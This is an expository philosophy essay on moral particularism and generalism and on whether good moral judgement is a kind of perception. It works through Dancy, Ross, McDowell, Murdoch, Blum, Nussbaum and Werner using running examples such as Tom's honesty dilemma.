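# Moral Particularism and Moral Perception: Judging Situations Without Principles

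## What particularists and generalists disagree about

Moral particularism is a family of views on which moral truth, moral thinking or good conduct does not depend on moral principles. Moral generalism is the opposing family. Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill held very different moral theories, but both were generalists. As Väyrynen notes in *Moral Particularism* (2011), each thought that general principles can capture the right thing to do, whatever that is. Particularism in its current form took shape in Britain from around 1980, and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has done the most to develop it.

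Suppose Maya has spent four years on a novel and plans to quit her job next month to write full time. She asks her friend Tom for his honest opinion of the manuscript. Tom thought it was bad. Should he tell her?

Tom could decide by principle. If he holds that lying is always wrong, he can't tell her that he loved the book, and he mostly has to choose his words. If he holds a looser set of principles, one against lying and another against hurting people, he notices that both apply and has to judge which matters more this time. Either way, he starts with general claims and asks which of them apply to his situation.

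Or he could decide by looking at the case. Maya has about eight months of savings. She came to Tom rather than to her mother because he doesn't flatter people, and she will act on what he tells her. He concludes from this that he should tell her the truth before she hands in her notice. If Maya were dying and had written the book only for her grandchildren, he would say something kind about the chapters he liked. He wouldn't think of this as an exception to a rule, because he wasn't applying one.

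The disagreement is easy to exaggerate. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* under the same title, complains that particularists often claim as their own what everyone believes: that details matter, that nobody should make moral decisions mechanically, and that even applying a rule takes judgement. A generalist Tom can look at Maya's circumstances as closely as anyone. A particularist Tom can learn from other cases, since Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, allows him to think that because a feature mattered last time, it might well matter now, but not that it must.

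Generalists and particularists disagree about whether correct and reliable moral judgment depends on general moral truths. A generalist thinks that Tom's verdict is correct because some general moral truth covers the case, or that Tom can judge such cases reliably only because he has some grasp of such truths. A particularist thinks that the facts about Maya are enough to make the verdict correct, and that Tom's sensitivity to those facts is enough to make him reliable.

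### What counts as a principle

A moral principle is a general claim that links a kind of act, or a feature of acts, to a moral status in order to explain or guide particular judgements. On Väyrynen's account, it must also hold for cases that have not happened and explain why an act has the status it has. Suppose Tom looks back over his life and finds that every lie he told a friend was a mistake. This summary of past cases doesn't imply that lying to Maya tomorrow would be wrong, or explain why the earlier lies were wrong, so particularists can accept it as a rule of thumb. Both sides can also accept trivial truths. For example, if "murder" just means wrongful killing, then murder is wrong.

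A moral principle can be understood as a standard, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or as a guide, which people use when deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success, but an investor can't decide what to buy from that alone. She can follow "Hold a diversified portfolio", though it doesn't explain what success consists in.

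Utilitarians usually treat their main principle, that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, only as a standard of rightness. They expect people to make everyday decisions using ordinary maxims such as "keep your promises", and some think that, by the principle's own standard, nobody should use it to decide what to do. Kant meant his categorical imperative both to explain why acts are wrong and to help people avoid them. One version of it is to act only on maxims that one could at the same time will as universal law.

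A principle can give useful guidance even if applying it takes judgement, so the need for judgement is no objection to generalism. Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule is useful even though someone has to judge whether it applies to a Jeep mounted there as a war memorial.

It is less clear what it means for a standard to explain something, and generalists disagree about it. Gideon Rosen and David Enoch treat the principle as part of what makes a particular lie wrong, much as a statute is part of what makes someone's conduct illegal. Selim Berker holds that the non-moral facts about the lie alone make it wrong, and that the principle contributes to the explanation by referring to those facts. Dancy leaves the principle out of the explanation. When someone says "that's stealing, so you shouldn't do it", a generalist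 is likely to hear a shortened argument with a missing premise, that stealing is wrong. Dancy thinks the speaker is pointing to the feature that makes this act wrong, not giving an argument with a missing premise.

### Pro tanto reasons and Ross's list

An absolute principle concerns the overall verdict on an act. An absolute principle against lying, for example, holds that every lie is wrong, whatever good it does. A pro tanto principle concerns one contribution to the verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses the example of a lie that saves a life. On the pro tanto principle against lying, the fact that it is a lie counts against telling it, but telling it may still be the right thing to do.

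Absolute principles have trouble with moral conflict. If all lies are wrong and all life-saving acts are right, a single life-saving lie refutes one of the two principles. Dancy objects that this makes moral conflict an illusion, because once the liar drops the false principle, she has no reason to feel torn. A theory with only one absolute principle avoids the problem, but it must assume that only one sort of thing ever matters morally, which Dancy thinks is plainly false.

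The more plausible generalist theories use pro tanto reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an act but that other considerations can outweigh. Dancy calls these contributory reasons. A reason's valence is whether it counts for or against the act. The fact that the truth will hurt Maya counts against telling her, so it has negative valence.

The classic theory of this kind comes from W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who was also a leading scholar of Aristotle. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, listed what he called prima facie duties:

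- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and also not lying, since he thought that entering a conversation involves an implicit promise to speak truly
- reparation for one's own past wrongs
- gratitude for services that others have done one
- justice, in the sense of matching happiness to merit
- beneficence, or making others better off
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

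Ross did not claim that his list was complete or final. He went on to include justice and self-improvement under beneficence, which leaves the five basic duties that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) attributes to him. He also apologised for the term "prima facie duty", because a prima facie duty is not strictly a duty and "prima facie" wrongly suggests something that may vanish on a closer look. He meant a real feature of the situation that would settle what to do if nothing else were morally significant, and that still counts when something else outweighs it.

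Ross's example is a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. On the way, one has a chance to prevent a serious accident or help its victims. Ross thinks one should stop and help, even though the promise still counts for something. But he denies that this is simply because helping produces more good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for him, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, with everything else equal. Ross thinks one should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

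Tom's problem fits the list fairly well. Lying to Maya would break the implicit promise to speak truly, and Ross also thought that telling someone a lie is, prima facie, a way of injuring them. But the truth will hurt her too, though it may spare her a year of poverty, and Tom can't get an answer from the list. In Ross's view, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he had no general rule for working out that balance. He compared the problem to judging a poem, where nobody deduces the beauty of the whole by tallying its good and bad lines. He thought the principles were as self-evident as the axioms of geometry, but that a verdict on a particular act was only ever a probable opinion.

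The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate describes Ross as apparently a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty. Väyrynen treats the question of whether principles determine the overall verdict as a dispute among generalists. Väyrynen's classification seems more useful, because present-day particularists challenge Ross's list of prima facie duties itself. They deny, for example, that a promise must always count in favour of keeping it, based on a view about context that they call holism about reasons.

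### Supervenience and thick concepts

Particularists and generalists generally accept supervenience, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Suppose two of Tom's friends have written bad novels, and he thinks he should be honest with one but not the other. If he is right, something else must differ between the cases, such as the friends' savings, their health, or exactly what they asked him.

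Supervenience can seem to settle the dispute in favor of generalism. If Tom is right to tell Maya the truth, then any act that matches a complete description of the non-moral facts about his act and the world in which he does it must also be right. The same holds for every other possible right act, so joining all these descriptions with "or" gives a true universal claim about rightness.

Neither side counts that claim as a principle. The descriptions would include many irrelevant facts, such as that someone acted east of Hollywood (Väyrynen's example), and may well be too long for a human being to think. Above all, they would not explain anything, since they would list the few facts that made honesty right alongside the colour of Maya's curtains without distinguishing between them. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith do argue from supervenience to principles, but they need a further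 premise about how people become competent with moral words.

A thick concept seems both to describe and to evaluate. Cruelty is the standard example. Calling Tom's answer cruel conveys something about how he treated Maya and also condemns it. Particularists disagree with each other about principles that use such concepts. Some accept that an act's being just is always a reason in its favour. This principle links one moral notion to another and leaves open which non-moral facts make an act just. Dancy rejects even principles like this. He argues that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is hardly a reason to do it.

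### Five forms of particularism

McKeever and Ridge (2005), in *The Many Moral Particularisms*, blame the slow progress of the debate partly on the number of different positions that can fairly claim the name. The encyclopedia entry on the debate separates five:

1. Principle eliminativism: there are no moral principles.
2. Principle scepticism: we do not have sufficient reason to believe that there are any.
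3. Principled particularism: a principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains all of them.
4. Anti-transcendental particularism: moral thought and judgement do not depend on a suitable supply of principles.
5. Principle abstinence: we ought not to be guided by moral principles.

A person can hold some of these views without the others. Suppose a utilitarian is sure that a single principle explains every moral verdict. She has also noticed that people who consult principles tend to argue themselves into whatever suits them, so she concludes that nobody should consult any principle when deciding what to do. She accepts principle abstinence but rejects eliminativism, scepticism and principled particularism. Someone else might think that no moral principle is true, but that most people would behave better if they stuck to "never lie to a friend" as though it were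 true. That person is an eliminativist about standards who rejects abstinence.

The word "depend" makes anti-transcendental particularism ambiguous, and the sister accepts only one reading of it. She agrees that people can reach correct judgements without relying on principles, but she denies that the correctness of a judgement is independent of principles, since she thinks utility makes it correct.

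In his 2004 book, Dancy argues that moral thought does not depend on principles. This claim is weaker than eliminativism, because someone who holds it can admit that morality happens to display patterns, and even that a few principles are true. A generalist therefore cannot refute it by producing a true principle, and has to show that moral thought does depend on principles.

Dancy claims that people can make moral judgements without principles. Chappell points out that this is obviously true if taken literally. Many generalists would agree, but say that people who judge without principles are unlikely to get things reliably right. The claim worth arguing about is that people can judge well without principles, and that good judges normally do.

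Chappell's second complaint is that Dancy demands too much of principles. At one point Dancy requires them to determine and explain the moral status of every action, and to be learnable and usable in new cases. Elizabeth Anscombe did not believe in such principles, so this standard would make her a particularist, though Chappell regards her as about as clear a case of a non-particularist as one could find. The complaint seems fair. A more serious opponent for Dancy would hold that learnable principles explain the moral status of most actions and help in some new cases, and this view is harder to refute.

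### Where the dispute came from

Particularists usually trace their view to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he warned against looking for more exactness in ethics than the subject allows. He held that ethical generalizations are true only "for the most part", and that in particular cases "judgment depends on perception". Scholars disagree about whether this makes him a particularist. Generalism has no comparable founder, presumably because the great generalists defended it indirectly, by defending their own principles.

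The modern debate begins with two English-language books. On some readings, A. C. Ewing argued in *The Morality of Punishment* (1929) that only two principled accounts of morality were plausible, one based on consequences and the other on duties, and that because neither was defensible, morality was not a matter of principle. In his 1930 book, Ross quotes Aristotle's remark about perception in the original Greek when he runs out of rules for weighing one duty against another. The course notes *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* translate it as "The decision rests with perception."

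Dancy's immediate opponent was R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgements are universalizable. Someone who judges that Tom ought to tell Maya the truth must, to be consistent, judge the same of anyone in a situation just like Tom's. Hare took the idea from Kant and argued from it to a form of consequentialism, with its own version of the split between standards and guides. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy called his own conclusions the "mirror image" of Hare's. He took Hare to claim further that a feature which is a reason in one context is a reason with the same valence in every context where it occurs. This does not follow from universalizability as just stated, which covers only exactly similar situations, and David McNaughton and Piers Rawling have questioned whether Dancy reads Hare correctly. Dancy told Chappell that Hare coined the word "particularism".

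Particularists' positive view is that a good person sees what a situation calls for. Much of this view comes from John McDowell, who does not usually call himself a particularist. McNaughton drew on both McDowell and Dancy in *Moral Vision* (1988), which grew out of an undergraduate course he and Dancy taught together at Keele.

Generalists used to argue mostly for one principle or another. Väyrynen explains that this strategy does little against particularists, because establishing a single modest principle leaves most of morality uncovered, and any principle broad enough to cover all of it will be highly controversial. So generalists began to look for reasons why morality would need principles at all, whichever ones turn out to be true. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, picks out Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* and McKeever and Ridge's reply, *Principled Ethics*, as the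 two books that brought the argument to a head.

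## Seeing what matters in a situation

Before Tom can decide whether to tell Maya the truth, he has to notice that there is something to decide. He might have heard her question as a request for encouragement and told her he loved the book. Her savings and her plan to quit her job wouldn't have crossed his mind, so the problem wouldn't have been that he gave them too little weight. Many particularists, and the philosophers they draw on, think that much of moral skill lies in what a person notices before deliberating.

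### Aristotle and Wiggins

Aristotle's remark that judgement depends on perception comes from a passage about anger. He thinks a good-tempered person gets angry neither too readily nor too rarely, but that it is hard to define how, with whom, over what and for how long one should be angry. People blame only those who stray far from the right amount, and Aristotle doubts that any formula can fix how far is too far, because that depends on the particulars and one has to perceive it.

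Later in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates this kind of perception from the perception of colours and sounds, and compares it to seeing that a figure is a triangle. He also advises people to heed the opinions of the old and experienced, even when they offer no proof, because experience has given them an eye for such things. He evidently thought that people acquire this ability, and that some have more of it than others.

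The British philosopher David Wiggins called this ability "situational appreciation" in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76). He was arguing against the idea that practical reasoning is mostly finding means to a goal one already has. If Tom wants to be in Leeds by noon and only the 9.15 train will get him there, his reasoning is easy to lay out. If he wants to be a good friend to Maya, the hard part is working out what that would involve this afternoon. Wiggins observed that situations seldom come labelled with all the human concerns they touch, so a person has to find those concerns by picking out some features of the situation and passing over others. Philosophers call it salience when a feature stands out to a person as mattering.

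### Kindness as a sensitivity

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, takes the word "salient" from Wiggins and gives the account of moral perception on which many particularists rely. His main example is kindness. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and she does so because the situation requires it, not from blind instinct, as a lioness defends her cubs. She must therefore be aware of what the situation requires. Since she is reliably right, McDowell counts her awareness as knowledge, and he calls the underlying sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". If she needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, her act would not be an act of kindness. The sensitivity therefore fully explains her kind acts, and McDowell concludes that it is the virtue itself. She doesn't need the concept of kindness, as long as she thinks of what she does as "the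 thing to do".

Kindness takes more than being gentle with people's feelings. Sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right to something, even though respecting it will upset somebody else. A person who always spared feelings would get these cases wrong, and McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue produces only right conduct. The kind person must therefore also be sensitive to rights, which fairness requires. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of virtues, so he concludes that there is a single complex sensitivity, and that words like "kind" and "fair" mark similarities among the actions it produces. On this view, Tom would not count as kind if he praised every friend's novel to avoid hurting them. That seems right, but the general conclusion is harder to accept. It implies that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all, yet most people would say they know someone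 who is kind but somewhat cowardly.

McDowell uses salience to explain particular actions. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble. His concern for his friends and his awareness that this friend is in trouble would explain his behaviour equally well even if he had thought that, all things considered, he ought to be at the party. To understand the act as virtuous, we also need to know why this concern moved him when others could have. McDowell answers that the friend's trouble was the fact that stood out to the person. In McDowell's reconstruction, the person first sees all the facts that might matter in light of his whole conception of how to live, and one of them stands out. That fact and the matching concern then produce the action.

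McDowell argues that a ranking of concerns, such as friends in trouble before parties, can't replace the first step because no one could draw up rankings in advance for every predicament. He bases this argument on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule, and it is separate from the description of what a kind person notices.

### Silencing

An obvious objection to identifying virtue with a way of seeing is that two people might see a situation in the same way, but only one of them might act well. Virtue would then include not only the way of seeing but also whatever the other person lacks.

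McDowell replies that they don't see it in quite the same way. Following Aristotle, he says that a desire to do something else clouds the second person's appreciation of what he sees. He supports this with Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence, or self-control. A self-controlled soldier wants to run away and masters the urge, while a courageous soldier has no urge to master. Suppose the courageous soldier decides by weighing the danger, as a reason to run, against the importance of holding his position. If he gives the danger some weight, it is hard to say why he shouldn't also feel a proportionate inclination to run, and he would then look just like the self-controlled soldier.

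McDowell's solution is that once a courageous person sees that the situation requires him to stay, the danger is no longer any reason for him to leave, so he doesn't weigh it against anything. McDowell says that the requirement silences the danger, where others would say that the requirement outweighs it. He allows that courageous people still care whether they live.

The difference between overriding and silencing a consideration is easier to see in a less dramatic case. *Virtuous Construal in Defense of Silencing* describes a dinner host who would like another piece of chocolate cake, but taking it would deprive a guest of a fair share. If virtuous people override such considerations, the cake's deliciousness gives her a reason to take the piece, but fairness and politeness defeat that reason, perhaps without any effort from her. If fairness silences the deliciousness, she has no reason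 at all to take it. Ross's broken promise to meet a friend is a case of overriding, because the promise is still a reason to go.

If honesty silences the hurt that the truth will cause Maya, her hurt gives Tom no reason to lie, though it can still be a reason to choose his words carefully. If honesty only outweighs the hurt, he has a reason to lie but a stronger reason not to.

In a footnote, McDowell adds that the size of a risk, compared with what is at stake, helps to determine whether courage requires facing it at all. This keeps the courageous person from being reckless, but it also makes silencing look more like weighing than it first did, because the person has to consider both the danger and the goal before the danger stops counting as a reason. McDowell can say that the person does this by appreciating the particular case, without a scale to consult, but a critic may reasonably think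 that this describes weighing done well.

Other critics find silencing implausible as a picture of human virtue. They would drop it and say that a virtuous person differs from a self-controlled one only in not being torn. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that rejecting silencing undermines this distinction too. If doing the right thing can involve a real loss, and a good person can justifiably feel bad about that loss, there is no principled reason why she can't also feel torn. Critics of silencing then have to accept a less sharp line between virtue and self-control. That seems worth accepting, since Tom doesn't seem a worse friend for feeling sick all morning about what he has to tell Maya.

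Particularists don't have to accept McDowell's view of silencing. A person can see that one thing matters more than another without the other ceasing to matter, so good judgement could still be a kind of seeing even if McDowell is wrong about silencing. Silencing still has defenders. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, sets out McDowell's version and argues, against a Kantian objection, that ordinary moral reasons need no further grounding in pure practical reason.

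### Murdoch's mother-in-law

The soldier and the host both have something to do, but Iris Murdoch, a philosopher and novelist whose work McDowell cites, thought that moral perception matters even when there is nothing to do. In her essay *The Idea of Perfection*, which appeared in The Yale Review in 1964, she argued against a view of moral life she found in Stuart Hampshire, R. M. Hare and others, in which a person surveys the neutral facts and then freely chooses an action. She compared this to a customer looking over the goods in a shop and picking one.

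Murdoch's counterexample is a mother, M, who thinks that her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, pert, sometimes rude and tiresomely juvenile. M has very correct manners and never lets any of this show. In time, she comes to think that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, so she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified. Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died in the meantime. Since M's outward behaviour is beautiful throughout, any change must be in her mind.

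Murdoch thinks that M has done something morally good, though no observer could have recorded an action. She calls it attention, a word she takes from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and explains it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". The change shows up in M's vocabulary. Words like "vulgar" and "spontaneous" express thick concepts, and Murdoch thinks that moral thinking relies more on such words than on "good" and "right".

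If Murdoch is right about M, the moment of choice matters less than philosophers tend to assume. She writes, "I can only choose within the world I can see," and what people see depends on many small acts of attention they have already performed, so most of the choosing is over by the time an explicit choice comes up. People can't change what they see by deciding to, but they have slight and continual control over where they look. Murdoch even says that a person who attended properly would have no choices left to make. She compares this ideal to obedience, and it clearly resembles silencing.

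She does not claim that all moral life is like this. When people pay a bill or go somewhere because they promised to, they act for ordinary public reasons, as anyone would, and she does not object. She also allows that people may sometimes decide to ignore their vision and act "abstractly by rule", and that they may see better afterwards for having done so.

### The passenger with shopping bags

In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), Lawrence Blum describes a case that lasts a few minutes, whereas M's unfolds over years. John and Joan are sitting in a subway car with no free seats, and a woman in her thirties is standing near them with two full shopping bags. Both see the woman, but only Joan is aware that she is uncomfortable. Blum asks us to suppose that John tends to miss other people's discomfort, and he thinks this tendency is a moral failing.

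If Joan gives up her seat, she takes several steps that are easy to mistake for one. She notices the woman's discomfort, sees it as a reason to help, judges that offering her seat is the way to help, and stands up. People can go wrong at any of these steps. John doesn't notice the discomfort. Another passenger might notice it but not see it as a reason to help. Someone who wants to help might decide, wrongly, that an offer would insult the woman. A shy person might decide to offer his seat but fail to do so.

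Moral philosophers have mostly written about the judgement, where principles are most obviously useful. John never gets as far as judging. He may sincerely accept that one should relieve people's discomfort when it costs little, but the principle doesn't help him because he doesn't realize that it applies. In a more serious case from Blum, Theresa runs a department, and one of her employees, Julio, develops a painful leg condition and asks her to adapt his work to it. She accepts that the company must accommodate disabled staff, but she can't grasp how much pain he is in or how it affects his work, so she offers him less than he needs.

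These cases show that accepting the right principles is not enough for acting well, but they don't show that principles are unnecessary. Joan may notice tired passengers because somebody once taught her to give up her seat to them and she absorbed the lesson.

In another of Blum's cases, Tim, a white man, is waiting for a taxi near a Black woman and her daughter. A taxi passes them and stops for him, and he gets in, relieved. To see what may be wrong with this, Tim needs to know something about how drivers treat Black passengers, so looking harder at the taxi isn't enough. The kind of seeing that interests Blum draws on knowledge from outside the scene.

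Blum and McDowell would probably disagree about the shy passenger. If noticing and doing are separate achievements, the passenger can see everything Joan sees and still fail to get up. McDowell has to say that shyness, or a wish to avoid attention, clouds the passenger's view of the situation. But McDowell could say something similar about any failure to act, so nothing a person does could count against the claim that seeing is sufficient for acting well. His stated aim is fairly modest, though. He says in a note that he only means to show that nobody should dismiss the identification of virtue with knowledge out of hand.

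Some philosophers use evidence about expertise to support this view. Jennifer Lyn Wright, who counts Blum among those who have stressed moral perception, draws on empirical research showing how refined perception contributes to skilled performance, and argues that such perception is also central to mature moral agency. The comparison is plausible up to a point, but a tennis player finds out almost immediately whether she read a serve correctly, whereas John may never find out what he missed on the subway.

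### Nussbaum on description

Martha Nussbaum defends a more ambitious claim than Blum's, that describing a situation finely is itself moral work, not just preparation for it. Her main text in "Finely Aware and Richly Responsible" (1985) is Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*. Maggie Verver and her father Adam are unusually close, and their closeness has helped to damage both their marriages. They realize they have to part. Adam offers to move back to America with his wife, and does so without forcing Maggie to say why it is necessary.

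At the decisive moment Adam pictures Maggie as a creature floating and shining in a warm summer sea. Nussbaum regards this image as a moral achievement. Adam has thought of Maggie as his child, and now he sees a grown woman with desires and pleasures that have nothing to do with him. Nussbaum thinks that saying only that he recognized her independence leaves out what made his response good. A father who pictured his daughter grudgingly, as someone slipping out of his hands, might also recognize her independence and make the same offer in the same words, but Nussbaum thinks he would have done something morally different. If so, the details of the description are part of what we assess, and a novel can contain moral knowledge that a paraphrase would lose.

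She wants perception to work alongside general commitments, not replace them. A perceptive person with no standing obligations might just follow the impressions of the moment. Obligations also need perception, because someone without it would carry them out bluntly. She speaks of a conversation between the two, in which an agent brings rules and past commitments to a situation and finds out what they mean there.

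In *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, Hole questions Nussbaum's view that perception comes first. He poses a dilemma about whether our perception of moral particulars involves inference. If Adam infers that Maggie is independent of him, a generalist will ask whether his premises include a general belief about grown children. If he infers nothing, it is harder to say what justifies him in trusting the image.

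The novel is also awkward evidence, because James controls what the reader sees, and even a very fine description of one person can leave another out. Adam's wife, Charlotte, has little say in the move to America, and readers who attend to her tend to find Adam less admirable.

### Rules that people follow without stating them

Most native speakers of English hear at once that something is wrong with "a leather old brown bag". They don't deduce this from anything, and few could say what the rule is. Still, there is a rule, or something close to one, that adjectives of age usually come before those of colour, and those of colour before those of material.

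McKeever and Ridge object to the perceptual picture by comparing morality to grammar. A person can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even though rules govern grammar, so being able to just see what a situation requires doesn't show that no rules govern morality. The objection is sound on this point, since people can tell by introspection that they didn't consult a rule, but not whether they have absorbed one. Believing in moral perception also doesn't commit anyone to particularism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate, Robert Audi has developed a perceptual account without becoming a particularist. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, presents moral perception as common ground between the two sides, who disagree about whether rules play an essential part in it.

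Particularists can reply that they never meant the perceptual picture to prove their view. As the encyclopedia entry explains, it offers indirect support. If the best moral judges reliably get things right without consciously turning to principles, generalists need to explain why principles should be so central to moral theory. McDowell uses a separate argument from Wittgenstein to argue for the absence of rules, rather than inferring it from the immediacy of moral perception.

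The cases of John and Theresa are good evidence that nobody can get by on principles alone, because someone has to notice the facts to which a principle applies. This counts seriously against any theory that treats moral skill as mostly a matter of having the right principles, but a careful generalist can accept that principles are not enough. Sabina Vaccarino Bremner argues that Kant did. On her reading, his theory of reflective judgement explains how people pick out the salient particulars from which they form their maxims, and a particular that doesn't fit can lead them to revise a moral principle.

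The perceptual picture also lends some support to principle abstinence. If good judges do well without consulting principles, then consulting them isn't essential, though it might still help most people, including some good judges on bad days. The picture has almost no bearing on principles understood as standards. Joan could be just as good at noticing discomfort whether or not a single true principle explains every case she gets right.

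Particularists could point to a difference between ethics and grammar. Linguists have written many rules that predict which new sentences speakers will reject, but moral philosophers have produced nothing that predicts the verdicts of good judges nearly as well. This may be because no such principles exist, or because good judges are harder to identify than native speakers and agree with each other less.

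### Badly trained attention

M's first view of her daughter-in-law, D, was also a way of seeing, since D's vulgarity was as plain to M then as D's simplicity was later. Murdoch was well aware of this, and she thought that mental energy flows more readily into convincing false pictures than into accurate ones, that such pictures come with a whole vocabulary, and that "a smart set of concepts may be a most efficient instrument of corruption".

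Suppose a teacher has spent twenty years at a school where the staff regard boys from one part of town as insolent. When one of these boys answers back, the teacher sees insolence, but when a boy from elsewhere says the same thing in the same tone, he sees high spirits. He doesn't infer either from a theory about neighbourhoods, and his colleagues, who had the same training, see what he sees. His perception is quick, confident and shared by experienced people, so it has the usual outward signs of expertise. The title of *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (2005) refers to a worry of this kind about views like McDowell's. If people's moral training determines what they see, and they check what they see by looking again with the same training, their existing outlook may never be challenged.

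Onora O'Neill has a related concern that, without principles, moral knowledge would rest on "mere, sheer perception", and people who disagreed could only report how things looked to them. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, thinks her objection rests on a caricature, although he grants that some particularist writing invites it. Dancy has spoken of the authority of the present case and of a duty to look really closely at it. Smith argues that looking closely isn't enough to know that one has a reason to act, because someone with no prior concepts or experience couldn't recognize a reason. Once particularists admit this, they can also admit ways of arguing that go beyond the present case. Dancy now says that people who disagree can make progress by bringing up other situations that are similar in some respects and different in others. For example, a colleague could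 ask the teacher what he would have thought if the other boy had answered back.

McDowell adds that a conversation need not end with "Don't you see?" One can redescribe the case or remind the other person of the point of the disputed concept, and these count as appeals to reason even though they don't compel agreement as a proof does. He also denies that his view encourages people to judge every situation confidently. He says that moral reality is very hard to see clearly, and that anyone who knows how selfish fantasy distorts our vision will hesitate to claim they have got it right.

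The second reply is good advice, but it mostly reaches people who already suspect themselves, as M did and the teacher doesn't. M came to suspect herself by applying a generalization to her own case, that jealous and snobbish people tend to see faults that aren't there. A generalist might take this as evidence for relying on general knowledge over fresh looking. A particularist can answer that M's generalization is about when to distrust one's perception, and so isn't a principle about what makes acts right or wrong.

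Particularists can also reply that the objection applies to generalism, since people learn bad principles as easily as bad habits of attention. Dancy complains that generalism leads people to look away from the case, for example when they insist on an unjust decision because they made a similar one before. And a principle against insolence would not correct the teacher, because he would use the same perception to judge who is being insolent. A rule in plainer terms might do better. If he had to give the same detention to every boy who interrupts, he could count the interruptions and notice something he had missed. But following such a rule would also mean ignoring real differences between the boys, as particularists expect.

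Murdoch concedes that in real life people might disagree about whether M has come to see D justly or is deluding herself. She stipulates that M has improved, and she supposes that D is no longer around, so that the change can only be in M. But D is also the person best placed to show M any remaining error in how she sees her.

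## Whether wrongness can literally be perceived

It is unclear how literally to take the claim that a good person sees what to do. McDowell hedged when he called a kind person's sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity", and Murdoch's M changed her view of D without seeing her again. Much of the debate starts from an example in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman. You round a corner and find a group of young hoodlums pouring gasoline on a cat and setting it alight. Harman writes that you don't have to work anything out, because "you can see that it is wrong".

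Someone who agrees with Harman's sentence could mean any of three things:

- The wrongness appears in your experience, as the orange of the flames does.
- Your experience justifies you in believing that the act is wrong, without any inference.
- "See" is a figure of speech for a judgement that comes quickly.

Wrongness might appear in your experience only because you already believed that cruelty to animals is wrong. If so, it would be odd to cite the experience as independent support for that belief. You might also know without inference that the act is wrong, through some kind of intuition, even if you saw only flames and a cat. Ordinary usage doesn't settle these questions, since people also say they "see" that an argument is invalid.

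A straight stick half under water looks bent. Philosophers say that the experience inaccurately represents the stick as bent, and they call what an experience represents its content. Almost everyone agrees that experience can represent colours, shapes and movement, and many think it can represent more complicated properties too. Susanna Siegel imagines someone who takes a job cutting down all the pines in a mixed wood. After a few weeks the pines stand out to him at a glance, and Siegel argues that his experience now represents them as pines.

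In *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, Smithies doubts that experience represents moral facts in this way. If the teenagers were only acting in a play, you would be mistaken to think they were doing something wrong, but you wouldn't be having a visual illusion, as you are with the stick. This test is less decisive than it seems, because people might also hesitate to speak of an illusion when a good plastic pine looks like a pine.

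### Norma and Pathos

Defenders of moral perception have mostly answered objections to it. Werner (2016), in *Moral Perception and the Contents of Experience*, gives a positive argument, with the same structure as Siegel's argument about pines:

1. Norma and Pathos both come round Harman's corner and see the same scene. Norma is an ordinary adult. Pathos can work out what others feel from their voices and behaviour, but their distress produces no matching feeling in him.
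2. What it is like for Norma to see the burning cat differs from what it is like for Pathos.
3. The best explanation of this difference is that Norma's experience represents the burning as bad and Pathos's doesn't.
4. So experience can represent at least one moral property.

People like Pathos exist, and some psychologists think that psychopaths are among them. Werner supports the second premise with laboratory studies of adults who score highly on a standard checklist for psychopathy. When they look at pictures of sad faces, their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, rises much less than other people's. Most people also startle more at a sudden noise while looking at something unpleasant, such as a mutilated animal, than while looking at a smiling face. High scorers startle about equally in both cases. Werner admits that these physiological measurements don't prove that the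 experiences differ, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to ask for more.

To support the third premise, he points out that Norma's reaction tracks badness fairly reliably, that she wouldn't easily have it in her usual surroundings if nothing bad were happening, and that it leads her to believe that something bad is happening. Philosophers often accept conditions like these as sufficient for a mental state to represent something.

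Werner then argues against other explanations. The difference can't lie in what Norma and Pathos believe, because Pathos could learn the rule against burning cats and apply it just as fast, and the scene would still feel different to him. It can't lie in what they want either. If Norma knew that someone out of sight would shoot the children unless the cat burned, she would no longer want them to stop, but watching would still feel different to her than to Pathos. A failure to notice the cat's pain can't explain the difference, since people like Pathos do recognize pain. Finally, Werner answers the objection that Norma is aware only of her own distress by comparing her to a hiker who freezes at the sight of a snake. The hiker's fear presents the snake as dangerous and isn't just information about his pulse.

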